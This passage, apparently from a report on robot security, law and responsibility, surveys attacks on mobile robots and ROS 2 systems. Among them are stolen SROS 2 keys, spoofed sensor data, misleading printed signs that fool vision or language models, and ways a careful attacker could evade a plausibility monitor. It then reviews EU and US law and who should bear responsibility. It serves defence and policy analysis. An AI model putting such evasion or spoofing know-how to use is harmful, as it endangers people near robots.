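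In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) tested this on a QCar2, a self-driving research vehicle. A second vehicle on the same network but without the keys couldn't even list the protected message channels. PULSER assumes this kind of attacker, someone on the local network who sends false LiDAR scans.

The researchers then gave the attacker the keys, which a tampered installation package had copied when the vehicle's owner created them. With the keys, the attacker could send messages that the other programs accepted as genuine. False driving commands made the vehicle brake on a clear road or accelerate until it crashed, and false distances to a stop sign made it stop too early or not at all. Sakib and colleagues describe one trial of each kind, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

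Theft of keys matters more because robot builders rely so heavily on other people's software. Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, found that 45 of 54 open-source ROS 2 projects used packages from outside developers. They also found weaknesses in SROS 2 itself:

- The credentials are tied only to a program's name, so another program can take that name and use leaked credentials.
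- Several programs may send messages on one channel, and the receiver can't tell which of them sent a particular message.
- An operator who discovers a leak must wait for the credentials to expire or replace the security files on every robot and restart the programs.
- A bridge to the older ROS 1 system, which lacks these protections, lets messages from the unprotected side through to protected channels.

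In simulations, a cleaning robot opened a door that only another robot had permission to open, and a malicious program shifted a driverless car's estimated position by sending false messages on a channel it was allowed to use. Xia and colleagues recommend tying each credential to a single program, labelling each message with its verified sender and inspecting third-party packages before use. They reported the flaws to the ROS 2 developers, who acknowledged them.

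Developers also often switch the protection off because it slows messages down, according to research cited by Sakib and colleagues. Such delays kept Schaefer and colleagues from testing SROS 2 against PULSER.

However well SROS 2 works, it can't stop a mirror or a crate, because it only protects messages after a sensor has produced them.

### Monitors, lower speeds and human help

A runtime monitor checks the robot's data or behaviour while the robot is working, regardless of who sent the data. Sakib and colleagues suggest testing whether each message is physically plausible, though they didn't try it. One of their false messages placed the stop sign 5 metres away, which is a reasonable distance, so a simple limit on distances would accept it. But the attacker kept sending 5 metres while the vehicle drove towards the sign. A monitor that compared successive distances with the wheel speed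 would detect that the distance wasn't shrinking as it should. A more careful attacker could evade this check by sending distances that start too large but shrink at the right rate.

The remedy for misleading signs by Chang and colleagues also works as a monitor, since it checks text before the robot acts.

After an alarm, the robot can stop or slow down. Stopping is simple but gives the attacker a way to block the robot, so builders may prefer to make it slow down. At 1 metre per second and with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the delivery robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. At 30% of that speed, the setting in the Nav2 demonstration, it needs 4.5 centimetres, and a collision has only 9% of the energy it would have at full speed. A slow robot also has more time to detect a door frame that its map puts in the wrong place, but it will still drive down a staircase that no sensor detects.

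At 30% speed, the robot takes 67 seconds to travel the 20-metre corridor instead of 20. An attacker who can keep it in slow mode for the whole corridor delays it by 47 seconds, slightly more than the crate did. A slow robot also spends more than three times as long within range of a mirror or a laser. Slow mode should therefore end as soon as independent readings agree again, and the operator should log how often it starts and where.

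Some problems need a person, who can often recognise a mirror, a joke sign or a protester through the robot's camera, and can reroute the robot or send a colleague to move a crate. The number of people needed depends on whether problems arrive one at a time. Suppose 20 robots each make 20 trips a day, 2% of trips need help, and each case takes ten minutes. That makes eight cases and 80 minutes of work a day, which one person can do alongside another job.

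An attacker who blocks all 20 robots at once creates 200 minutes of work. If one person frees them in turn, a robot waits 105 minutes on average, and the last one waits over three hours. To free them all within 20 minutes, the operator would need ten people, who would have almost nothing to do on other days. Sharing staff between many sites reduces the cost, unless someone attacks the sites at the same time through a cloud service.

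Remote staff also depend on what the robot sends them, so an attacker who controls the camera messages may mislead them too. The remote connection gives attackers another way in, as it did with Yarbo's mowers. Staff can also make bad decisions when the pictures are good. In the Waymo case that Wan and colleagues describe, remote staff twice made matters worse.

### Attacks against defences

In the matrix below, "robot" means a test on a physical robot, and "simulation" includes recorded data and calculations. "Untested" means the defence might help, but no cited study tested it against that attack. A dash means the defence doesn't address the attack. The remedy for misleading signs counts as a monitor. Most of the tests concern false data, but the crate, which costs an attacker almost nothing, has no tested defence.

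| Attack | Inertial cross-check | Three or more sensors | Detection and speed change | Route planning | SROS 2 | Monitor or slow mode | Remote help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate or person in the way | – | – | – | Untested | – | Untested | Incidents only |
| Laser spoofing | Simulation | Untested | Untested | Untested | – | Untested | Untested |
| Moving mirror | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | – | Untested | Untested |
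| False satellite signals | Bypassed in PX4 tests | Untested | Untested | Simulation | – | Untested | Untested |
| Altered data in place recognition | Untested | Untested | Simulation | – | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Misleading sign | – | – | – | – | – | Robot arm, single cases | Untested |
| False messages, sender without keys | Untested | Robot, speed only | Untested | Untested | Robot | Untested | Untested |
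| False messages, sender with stolen keys | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Bypassed on a robot | Untested | Untested |

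## What does the law require, and of whom?

European law sets safety results that a robot must achieve before anyone may sell it. The maker can choose how to achieve them and doesn't have to install any particular defence, such as a third position sensor. Separate rules determine who pays if the robot still hurts someone. In the United States, most of the law on these questions comes from older statutes and from court decisions about other machines.

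### The Machinery Regulation

The main European safety law for mobile robots is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. The version first printed gives 14 January 2027, but a correction in July 2023 moved the dates by six days, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm. Individual robots that makers placed on the market under the previous directive, before the regulation applies, may stay on sale.

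The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, which is anyone who makes a robot or has one made and markets it under their own name, or who builds one for their own use. An integrator that combines a chassis, a LiDAR and Nav2 into a delivery robot is therefore usually the manufacturer. A company that only operates robots it has bought is not the manufacturer, but it must carry out a new safety assessment if it substantially modifies one. The regulation largely leaves the protection of people during everyday use to national rules, such as those on employers' duties.

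The regulation covers only some of the robots in the earlier incidents. It covers the delivery robot in its office building. It also covers a robot that drives on the pavement, because EU type approval for motor vehicles applies only to vehicles designed to exceed 25 kilometres per hour. But the regulation's introduction excludes risks that arise from circulation on public roads, and its definitions don't settle whether a pavement is a public road. The regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use, which probably include DJI's robot vacuums. A robot mower such as Yarbo's is probably covered, because it is a garden machine.

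Annex III of the regulation lists the safety requirements. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", requires the maker to identify the software and data that the robot needs to meet the other requirements, and to protect them adequately against accidental or deliberate changes. Connecting another device to the robot, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The robot must also record evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration.

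For the delivery robot, the data to protect would include the forbidden zone around the stairs, because changing it could send the robot down them. The data would probably also include the LiDAR messages that PULSER replaced, if the robot relies on them to avoid people. A false obstacle that only lengthens the route is a harder case, because it delays the robot without making it unsafe.

The regulation has further rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can ensure its own safety in its working area without an operator's constant involvement:

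- It must work in an enclosed and protected zone, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, or both, depending on the risk assessment.
- Its movement must take account of the risks in the area where it is meant to work.
- Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function that sends a remote supervisor information and alerts. The supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state.
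- Its control system must perform the safety functions itself, even when a supervisor gives the orders.

If these rules had applied to the mower that climbed onto Hollister, and its remote connection counted as a supervisory function, Makris should not have been able to drive it into a person. If the connection counted as a remote control, the mower should have responded only to signals from the intended control units. A remote worker who steers a delivery robot round a crate also does more than a supervisor is allowed to do, and would probably count as a driver.

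Under the supervisory rule, autonomous machinery must not be able to operate while its supervisory function is inactive. An attacker who cuts the robot's radio link may therefore be able to stop it, and its maker can't lawfully prevent this by letting the robot carry on unsupervised. The regulation treats stopping as the safer outcome, and separately requires that losing the connection not itself create a hazard.

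The mower may also break the rules if its emergency stop button can be released remotely, as Makris claimed. The button must release only by "an appropriate operation", and releasing it must not restart the machine. However, these emergency stop rules don't apply to the travelling function, so they would cover the mower's blades but not its wheels. A general rule still requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command.

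### Does the regulation cover someone who only places an object?

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". These words don't mention computers or networks, so on a plain reading they cover a person who swings a mirror beside the robot's route as well as one who sends it false messages.

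The broader reading of section 1.2.1, which covers more than digital attacks, seems better, though no court has yet had reason to choose between the two. Section 1.1.9 already deals with digital tampering, so section 1.2.1 would add little if it covered only the same attacks. The regulation's introduction does suggest that the legislators had hackers in mind, because it discusses malicious third parties under "new digital technologies" and then mentions other EU laws on cybersecurity. But an introduction to an EU law helps to interpret the binding text and can't override it.

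Even on the broader reading, the rule covers only reasonably foreseeable attempts, and the robot has to withstand them only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". People have blocked, tipped and kicked delivery robots many times, so a maker would struggle to argue that such acts are unforeseeable. The evidence for attacks with moving mirrors comes from experiments, so a maker could argue that nobody does this outside a laboratory. An inspector could reply that the method is public and needs only a mirror.

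The attempt must also lead to a hazardous situation, and the regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A crate that makes a parcel 45 seconds late doesn't meet that definition, and the regulation doesn't require the robot to finish its work. A crowd of protesters doesn't meet it either, unless the robot stops somewhere dangerous, such as a pedestrian crossing or a fire exit.

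Some physical attacks fall under ordinary safety rules that apply regardless of motive. A robot that relies on obstacle detection should detect the hidden obstacle in a blindspot attack if hitting it could hurt someone, whether a thief or a careless colleague left it there. Section 1.5.11 requires that "external radiation does not interfere" with a machine's operation. Laser light and radio waves are radiation, so the rule as worded covers laser spoofing and false satellite signals that create a hazard. It is less clear whether the rule covers a mirror, which returns the robot's own light.

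The regulation also allows a maker to fall short of a requirement that can't be met with the current state of the art, but the maker must come as close as possible. A maker could use this exception to justify a robot's failure to detect every mirror, but not to justify a robot that accepts commands from strangers.

Investigators may still struggle to tell an attack from a fault, because the records the regulation requires need not include the raw LiDAR scans that would reveal a mirror. The regulation requires a log of interventions and safety-software versions, which must remain available for five years after each upload. Some autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Both records are meant to show national authorities that the machine complies.

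### Who pays after an accident in Europe?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. Under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older robots remain under the previous rules.

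An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements".

A breach of the Machinery Regulation can help an injured person prove a claim under the directive. Suppose that anyone on a robot's Wi-Fi can drive it without logging in, and a stranger uses this to run over a pedestrian. If the pedestrian shows that the maker broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent such accidents, the court presumes that the robot is defective, though the maker may try to prove otherwise. Once the claim is plausible, courts can also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume a defect if it fails to do so. This matters when only the maker has the robot's sensor data.

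If a defect contributed to the accident, the attacker's role doesn't reduce what the maker owes. If the pedestrian's losses are €20,000, the maker owes the full amount and may try to recover money from the attacker under national law. If the robot was as safe as people could expect and the attacker hurt the pedestrian anyway, the maker owes nothing under the directive. The dispute will therefore usually be about whether the robot was defective rather than how to divide the blame.

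An injured person's own fault can reduce their compensation. A court might award less to someone who knowingly lies down in a mower's path, as Hollister did for his test.

After a physical attack, it may be hard to prove that the robot was defective. A robot isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so LiDARs that reject foreign pulses don't by themselves make older models defective. A maker can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This defence weakens as researchers publish attacks. If a robot stays under the maker's control after the sale, for example because the maker can update it, knowledge that emerges later counts too.

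Control over updates also affects a maker's defences. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the product is still within its control and the defect comes from its software or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive doesn't directly order anyone to issue updates, but a maker that fails to issue a necessary one may have to pay for the resulting harm.

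The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, pre-signature text) exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. According to its introduction, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software, but the original developers can't. A volunteer who writes a faulty costmap layer for Nav2 would therefore owe the pedestrian nothing under the directive, but the company that sold the robot might owe full compensation. The exemption doesn't cover a business that charges for the same software.

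Mere delay doesn't count as damage. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes the defective robot itself and property that people use only for work. The introduction adds that purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability on its own. Under these rules:

- A customer whose parcel arrives two hours late has no claim.
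- A patient who becomes seriously ill because medicine arrives late has suffered covered damage, but must still show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the illness.
- A pedestrian who breaks a leg can claim lost wages, because they result from the injury.
- A warehouse whose robots stand still for a day can't claim, because only natural persons can suffer compensable damage under the directive.

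The warehouse may have a claim under its contract or under other national law. The operator isn't liable under the directive simply for running the robot, though an injured person may be able to sue it for carelessness. A delivery company that builds robots for its own use is both operator and manufacturer, so it can face both kinds of claim.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers connected products in general, including many that the Machinery Regulation leaves out. A robot vacuum, for example, isn't legally machinery, but it is a product with digital elements. The act's reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027.

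The reporting duties require a manufacturer to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security. These duties wouldn't necessarily have applied to Makris's discovery, because a researcher who finds a flaw and demonstrates it with permission isn't a malicious attacker.

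Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the security requirements from the act's first annex. Products must have a level of cybersecurity appropriate to their risks. They must also go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, if the maker's risk assessment shows that these two rules apply. The shared administrator password on Yarbo's mowers would be hard to reconcile with either rule.

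The requirement for secure defaults could also change how companies use ROS 2, whose security features are off unless a developer enables them. A maker that sells a networked robot with those features off would need other protection or a good reason to consider the risk low. Turning the features on may take engineering work as well as a change of settings, given the message delays in the PULSER tests.

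Other requirements in the annex cover unauthorised access, the integrity of commands and data, and the availability of essential functions. They fit false messages and network takeovers well, but not a crate, which exploits no flaw in the product's digital security. Laser spoofing fits only partly, because it corrupts the robot's data but does so through a sensor open to everyone.

### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

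Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, comes closest to naming the attacks on learned navigation. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, and must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which include adversarial patches and, arguably, printed instructions.

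In July 2026, EU legislators changed how this article applies to robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act itself, such as certain uses in employment, start on 2 December 2027. The regulation also removed machinery from direct application of most of the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

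The delay therefore affects only the AI-specific rules. From 20 January 2027, a robot that steers by a neural network must still meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirement to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts.

Many delivery robots may never count as high-risk in this sense. Under the AI Act's 2024 text, AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and product law also requires an outside body to assess it. The 2026 regulation adds that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A network that recognises people and triggers the brakes has that purpose, but a language model that only chooses which office to visit probably doesn't, even though a forged sign could make it send the robot to the wrong one.

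### Is tricking a robot hacking under US law?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. It developed in response to people breaking into computers, but someone who puts a misleading sign in front of a robot hasn't broken into anything. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) examined whether the act covers such tricks. Three of them had shown that the kind of classifier a driverless car might use could mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

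"Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?" applied the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to hypothetical cases based on real events and research, and concluded that it is unclear whether the act covers tricking a robot. The act's broad wording, and the courts' broad interpretation of it, favoured the view that it does. But a reading broad enough to punish someone who endangers a driverless car might also cover someone who wears make-up to defeat facial recognition, since both exploit the same weakness in machine learning.

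Calo and colleagues fear that this uncertainty will let some dangerous conduct go unpunished, discourage researchers from testing robots, and leave designers unsure of their security duties. They also argue that designers who ignore the risk of their robots being tricked are as irresponsible as those who neglect other kinds of security.

Prosecutors can use two main provisions of the act. The first covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. The second covers people who knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Damage includes impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system.

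The Supreme Court has since narrowed the first route. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the act limits which parts of a computer someone may enter, not their reasons for entering. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that collecting data from public web pages probably isn't access without authorisation, because the pages require no login.

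Neither case involved a sensor, but both make it harder to describe the use of a sign or a mirror as unauthorised access. A robot's camera captures whatever is in front of it, and anyone can stand there without a password. Makris's remote control of the mowers was different, because a stranger who did the same without consent would be using credentials without authorisation.

The second route doesn't require access, so these decisions affect it less. Someone who fires false laser pulses at a LiDAR arguably transmits information and impairs the integrity of the robot's data. A printed instruction might also count as information, although it is a stretch to say that a sheet of paper transmits anything. A crate transmits no information, and the robot's data about it are correct.

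Prosecutors can charge many of these acts under other laws. Carolyn Marvin was cited for disorderly conduct, and laws on theft, assault and damage to property cover robbing or toppling a robot. Federal bans on unlicensed radio transmission and deliberate jamming cover most false satellite signals. A person who leaves a crate in a corridor to delay a parcel may have committed no federal crime.

Researchers now have more protection than they did in 2018. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. This is a policy rather than a change in the law, so a later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't stop private companies from suing.

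### Negligence and product liability in the United States

US law on compensation comes mostly from the states and differs among them. A person who sues for negligence must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. In the classic formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

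where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose that giving each mower its own password costs $1 per machine and prevents a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million injury. The expected loss is $100, so leaving out the password is careless. If a cross-check against laser spoofing costs $20 and prevents a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same injury, the expected loss is $10, so the formula doesn't require the cross-check. These figures are invented. No one could confidently estimate the real probability of injury from spoofing without data from confirmed attacks.

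The defendant will often blame the criminal. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, says that a stranger's deliberate crime relieves a careless defendant of liability, unless the defendant should have realised that its conduct created an opportunity for such a crime. The defendant also stays liable if the likelihood of that crime is what made its conduct careless. Passwords exist to keep strangers out, so a maker that gives every mower the same one would struggle to argue that an intruder was unforeseeable. A maker whose robot is the target of the first mirror attack outside a laboratory could argue more convincingly that the attack was unforeseeable.

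In product liability cases, courts judge the robot rather than the maker's conduct. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. An injured person might propose a second, independent sensor as the alternative. The maker could answer that the sensor would cost too much or would fail against the same attack. In some states, courts instead consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

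People who sue before an attack happens have had little success. In *Cahen v. Toyota* (2017), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims that cars were vulnerable to hacking, because the alleged injury was too speculative. The owners in *Flynn v. FCA US* (2022) had stronger evidence of a flaw, since researchers had taken control of a Jeep remotely. They said they had paid too much for their vehicles, but the court found they had produced no evidence of that loss. Robot owners making a similar claim would need to prove that the flaw had already caused them a loss.

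Compensation for delay is hardly easier to get in the US than in Europe. US courts usually don't award damages in negligence or product liability for financial loss alone, so a customer with a late parcel would have to rely on the delivery contract.

A few statutes regulate security before anything goes wrong. California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features since 1 January 2020. For devices that people can log in to from outside the local network, makers can satisfy this requirement by giving each device a unique password or by making the owner set new credentials before first use. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against inadequate cybersecurity as an unfair business practice, as an appeals court confirmed in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015). Neither law specifically mentions attacks that use physical objects such as mirrors, signs or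 crates.

### What robot safety standards ask

Technical standards turn general legal duties into detailed requirements. They are usually voluntary, but if a European maker follows a standard officially recognised under the Machinery Regulation, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In the United States, an injured person may cite a standard as evidence of what a careful maker would have done.

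ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part addresses robot makers, and its second addresses integrators, who build robots into production lines and other applications. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects safety. It therefore covers an attack that changes a speed limit and could let an arm hit a worker, but not the theft of production data.

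The standard applies to programmable arms, including arms on mobile platforms, so it doesn't cover a delivery robot that has no arm. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, is a closer fit for a warehouse robot. It covers topics such as detecting people, braking and preparing the area where the trucks drive, but it addresses accidental hazards rather than attackers. A maker of pavement robots therefore has to combine standards written for other machines.

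### Duties compared

The table lists the main duties. The last column is an interpretation of each rule's wording, and no court has confirmed how the newer European rules apply to physical attacks.

| Duty | Duty-holder | Date | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect safety-critical software and data (Machinery Regulation) | Manufacturer, often the integrator | 20 January 2027 | Changed maps, software or messages that could make the robot dangerous |
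| Withstand foreseeable malicious attempts (Machinery Regulation) | Manufacturer | 20 January 2027 | Digital and probably physical attacks that create a hazard, but not mere delay |
| Work in a protected zone or detect dangerous obstacles (Machinery Regulation) | Manufacturer | 20 January 2027 | Hidden or misplaced obstacles that could hurt someone, whatever the motive |
| Compensate for harm from a defect (Product Liability Directive) | Manufacturer, maker of a defective component, sometimes the importer | Products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 | Any attack that exploits a defect and causes injury or other covered damage |
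| Report exploited flaws and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturer | 11 September 2026 | Attacks on the product's digital security |
| Design and maintain secure products (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturer | 11 December 2027 | Network takeovers, false messages, tampered software |
| Meet AI robustness requirements through the Machinery Regulation (2026 amendments) | Manufacturer of machinery with high-risk AI | By 2 August 2028 | Patches, misleading signs and other inputs designed to make a model err |
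| Don't break into or damage computers (CFAA) | Everyone, including attackers | Since 1986 | Network takeovers; laser spoofing and signs are unclear; not a crate |
| Include reasonable security features (California) | Maker of connected devices | 1 January 2020 | Unauthorised access, for example with a shared password |
| Take reasonable care and avoid defective designs (US state law) | Operator for its own care; maker for both | In force, varies by state | Foreseeable attacks that injure people or damage property |
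| Address security that affects safety (ISO 10218:2025) | Maker and integrator of industrial robots, usually voluntarily | Published in 2025 | Digital attacks that make a robot arm dangerous |

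## Who should be responsible for the defence?

The law gives most duties to manufacturers, but legislators may choose a party because it is easy to find and able to pay. That does not settle who should be responsible morally, and the answer may be different for who is to blame for an attack, who should prevent it and who should pay for the damage.

### Blame, prevention and payment

Calo and colleagues imagine an engineer at a driverless-car company who discovers during testing that a defaced stop sign can make the company's cars accelerate. The company's founder takes his own fleet off the road and then defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

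The founder is to blame, because he knew the danger and used it. The competitor may still have failed in a duty to prevent the crash, since its own engineers could have run the same test. The injured person needs money whether or not a court convicts anyone, and the money may come from an insurer that did nothing wrong.

A company in the competitor's position could object that the attacker is the one committing the crime. A homeowner with a weak lock is not a burglar's accomplice, and a company has to spend money on protection against vandals only because other people do wrong. If people get used to blaming the company, they may also start to treat attacks as a natural hazard that nobody is to blame for. These are good reasons to prosecute attackers and to keep calling them guilty.

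But the comparison with the homeowner fails when a robot can hurt strangers. A weak lock mainly puts the homeowner's own property at risk, while a poorly secured robot also endangers pedestrians, who can't secure it. Police usually catch an attacker after the harm, if at all, so someone else has to act beforehand. Giving the company that duty doesn't make the attacker less guilty. If only the company's own goods are at risk, the objection is much stronger, and the company can reasonably decide how much protection to buy.

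### Eight parties

The table lists who can affect whether an attack succeeds. One company may appear in several rows, such as a delivery firm that builds its own robots.

| Party | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Leave the robot alone | Nobody can rely on this |
| Algorithm author | State the algorithm's assumptions and known failures | Doesn't know which machines will use it |
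| Open-source maintainer | Fix flaws, choose safe defaults, warn users | Can't inspect robots or make anyone update |
| Sensor maker | Reject foreign signals, flag doubtful readings | Has no say over what stands in front of the sensor |
| Integrator | Choose and cross-check sensors, restrict messages, test the whole robot | Isn't at the site every day |
| Operator | Install updates, choose routes, answer alarms | Often can't change the design |
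| Site owner | Keep passages clear, control who enters | Usually can't see the robot's software |
| Public authority | Set minimum rules, pass on warnings, investigate | Acts slowly and at a distance |

Because so many parties are involved, each can truthfully point to another that could have stopped the attack. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the example of a company where so many people were involved in a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. The practical answer is to divide the work of defence before an attack, preferably in writing.

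*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that 86% of respondents to a survey at the 2020 European Robotics Forum held integrators and robot vendors responsible for cyber-incidents, while 14% held end-users responsible. The number of respondents is unknown, and organisers ran the survey during sessions on security, where the audience probably cared about the subject more than most. The survey also asked about cyber-incidents, so it doesn't show who people think should deal with a physical obstacle such as a crate.

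An earlier survey of 52 ROS users suggests that concern doesn't always lead to action. Of those surveyed, 73% thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26% said they had invested at all.

### Control, foresight, cost and benefit

Control is the oldest ground for responsibility. In *The responsibility gap*, an essay on machines that learn, Matthias (2004) argues that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose how to act. He says a machine's maker hands control to the operator through the operating manual. Someone who burns down their house through normal use of a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

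On this view, a manual shifts responsibility to the operator only as far as the operator can follow it. If an integrator writes "avoid reflective surfaces" in the manual of a hospital robot, the operator gains very little control, because hospitals are full of glass doors, mirrors and polished steel.

Those with control over a robot should be responsible only for attacks they could foresee, since nobody can prepare for an event they had no reason to expect. Integrators can raise the serious objection that no one can list every object, reflection and sign a robot might meet, and that an attacker will look for one that isn't on the list.

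This rules out a duty to predict every trick, but different tricks often lead to the same failure. Moving mirrors, false satellite signals and altered messages can all give the robot a wrong position. An integrator can therefore test how the robot handles a wrong position without knowing what might cause it, for instance by shifting the robot's estimated position by a metre and checking that it still stops before the stairs. The integrator can also test other failures by hiding an obstacle from the sensors or blocking every route.

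What counts as foreseeable also changes as people learn about attacks. In *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a study of liability, Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues expect US courts to pay close attention to whether anyone had exploited the same weakness before. They advise manufacturers and operators to keep up with known attacks.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different basis for assigning responsibility in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should aim to reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them, which is a reason to put the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. He and Jon Hirschoff later refined this, putting the cost on whoever is best placed to compare the two costs and act on the result.

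Suppose an integrator spends 200 hours restricting which programs may write to a robot's costmap, then sells the robot to 50 sites. That is 4 hours of work per site. If each site did the work itself, the total would be 10,000 hours, even if every site had someone with the skills. But a site can deal with a crate in a corridor more easily than the integrator can, because a passing porter can push it aside in a minute, while the integrator would have to add an arm to every robot.

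The last ground for assigning responsibility is benefit. A company that profits from putting robots on a pavement shouldn't leave the costs with pedestrians, who may gain nothing from the robots. Benefit is a better guide to who should pay than to who should do the work, because the party that profits may not know how to prevent an attack. If a courier company profits from robots in a hospital, but the hospital can keep its corridors clear at little cost, the company can pay the hospital to do it.

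### Should designers expect people to trick their robots?

Calo and colleagues consider ignoring tricks as irresponsible as neglecting security in general, mainly because tricking a system can have the same result as breaking into it. For example, an attacker can shut down a service by flooding it with traffic or by corrupting the data it learns from. If regulators punish only poor protection against break-ins, companies have too little reason to guard against tricks. Customers may not demand that protection either. Winkelman and colleagues point out that repeated thefts of personal data have not created strong consumer demand for better security, although they think hacked cars might.

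Calo and colleagues acknowledge a possible tension. They don't want prosecutors to treat every trick as hacking, but they do want companies to treat tricks as a security problem. The two aims are compatible, because a law that can send people to prison needs a narrower definition than a rule about what sellers owe the public. Calo and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could treat poor resistance to known tricks as a separate kind of unfair practice, without deciding whether tricking is hacking.

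The claim still goes too far if it means that every successful attack shows equal carelessness. A shared password has a cheap, well-known remedy, so leaving one in place is hard to excuse. But no one has reported testing a defence against a moving mirror, so an integrator that looked for one and found nothing is less at fault than one that never looked.

The integrator still has a duty when no remedy exists. It can lower the robot's speed, keep it away from stairs or tell customers about the weakness. The argument for holding the integrator responsible is most convincing when researchers have published a trick, ordinary people can carry it out and a tested remedy costs little. The printed notes that misled the food-sorting models nearly meet these conditions, because painting over the text was enough to stop them.

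Calo and colleagues want regulators to look at robots that are "too easy" to trick, but they acknowledge that someone still has to work out what "too easy" means.

### What do authors of free software owe?

Szvoren and colleagues conclude from their experiments that robots urgently need more robust planning algorithms, but the people who design those algorithms seem poorly placed to carry the defence. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A* in 1968, and people have since used it in video games and route finders as well as robots. They had no control over who could write to a walking robot's costmap in London. A different search method wouldn't have recognised the false obstacle either, unless it also received information about where the costmap entry came from.

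People who maintain open-source software have more control than the author of a published method, but they also have a strong argument against being held responsible. They give their code away, and the licence usually states that it comes without warranty. A student who publishes a costmap layer doesn't know whether someone will run it on a toy or on a 200-kilogram truck. If she had to certify it for every use, she would probably stop publishing. Other researchers then couldn't inspect the code, and companies would write their own versions in private, with flaws that are harder for outsiders to find.

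A disclaimer limits what users can demand from a developer, but it doesn't excuse hiding a flaw she knows about. Her duty can be small enough not to deter anyone from publishing code. She should describe the software's purpose honestly, offer a way to report flaws, and announce the ones she can't fix. The company that puts her code in a robot and charges for it should do the expensive testing, since it knows the intended use and earns the money.

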